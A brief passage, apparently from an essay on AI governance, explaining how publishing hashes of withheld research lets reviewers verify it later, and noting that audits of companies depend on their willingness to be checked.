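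Cryptography could make reports of withheld research harder to invent afterwards. An organisation can compute a hash of a private document, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single letter, and publish only the code. If it later releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text existed when the code was published. Reviewers could then compare the withheld work with what happened in the field, including whether others made the same discovery. An organisation could still leave out embarrassing cases, and reviewers would learn nothing about results that are never released.

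All these measures depend on companies wanting to be checked. An auditor who concluded that a company had withheld safety findings for commercial reasons would also need its permission to say so. Stan's account of the negotiations with evaluators suggests that companies may not readily give it.
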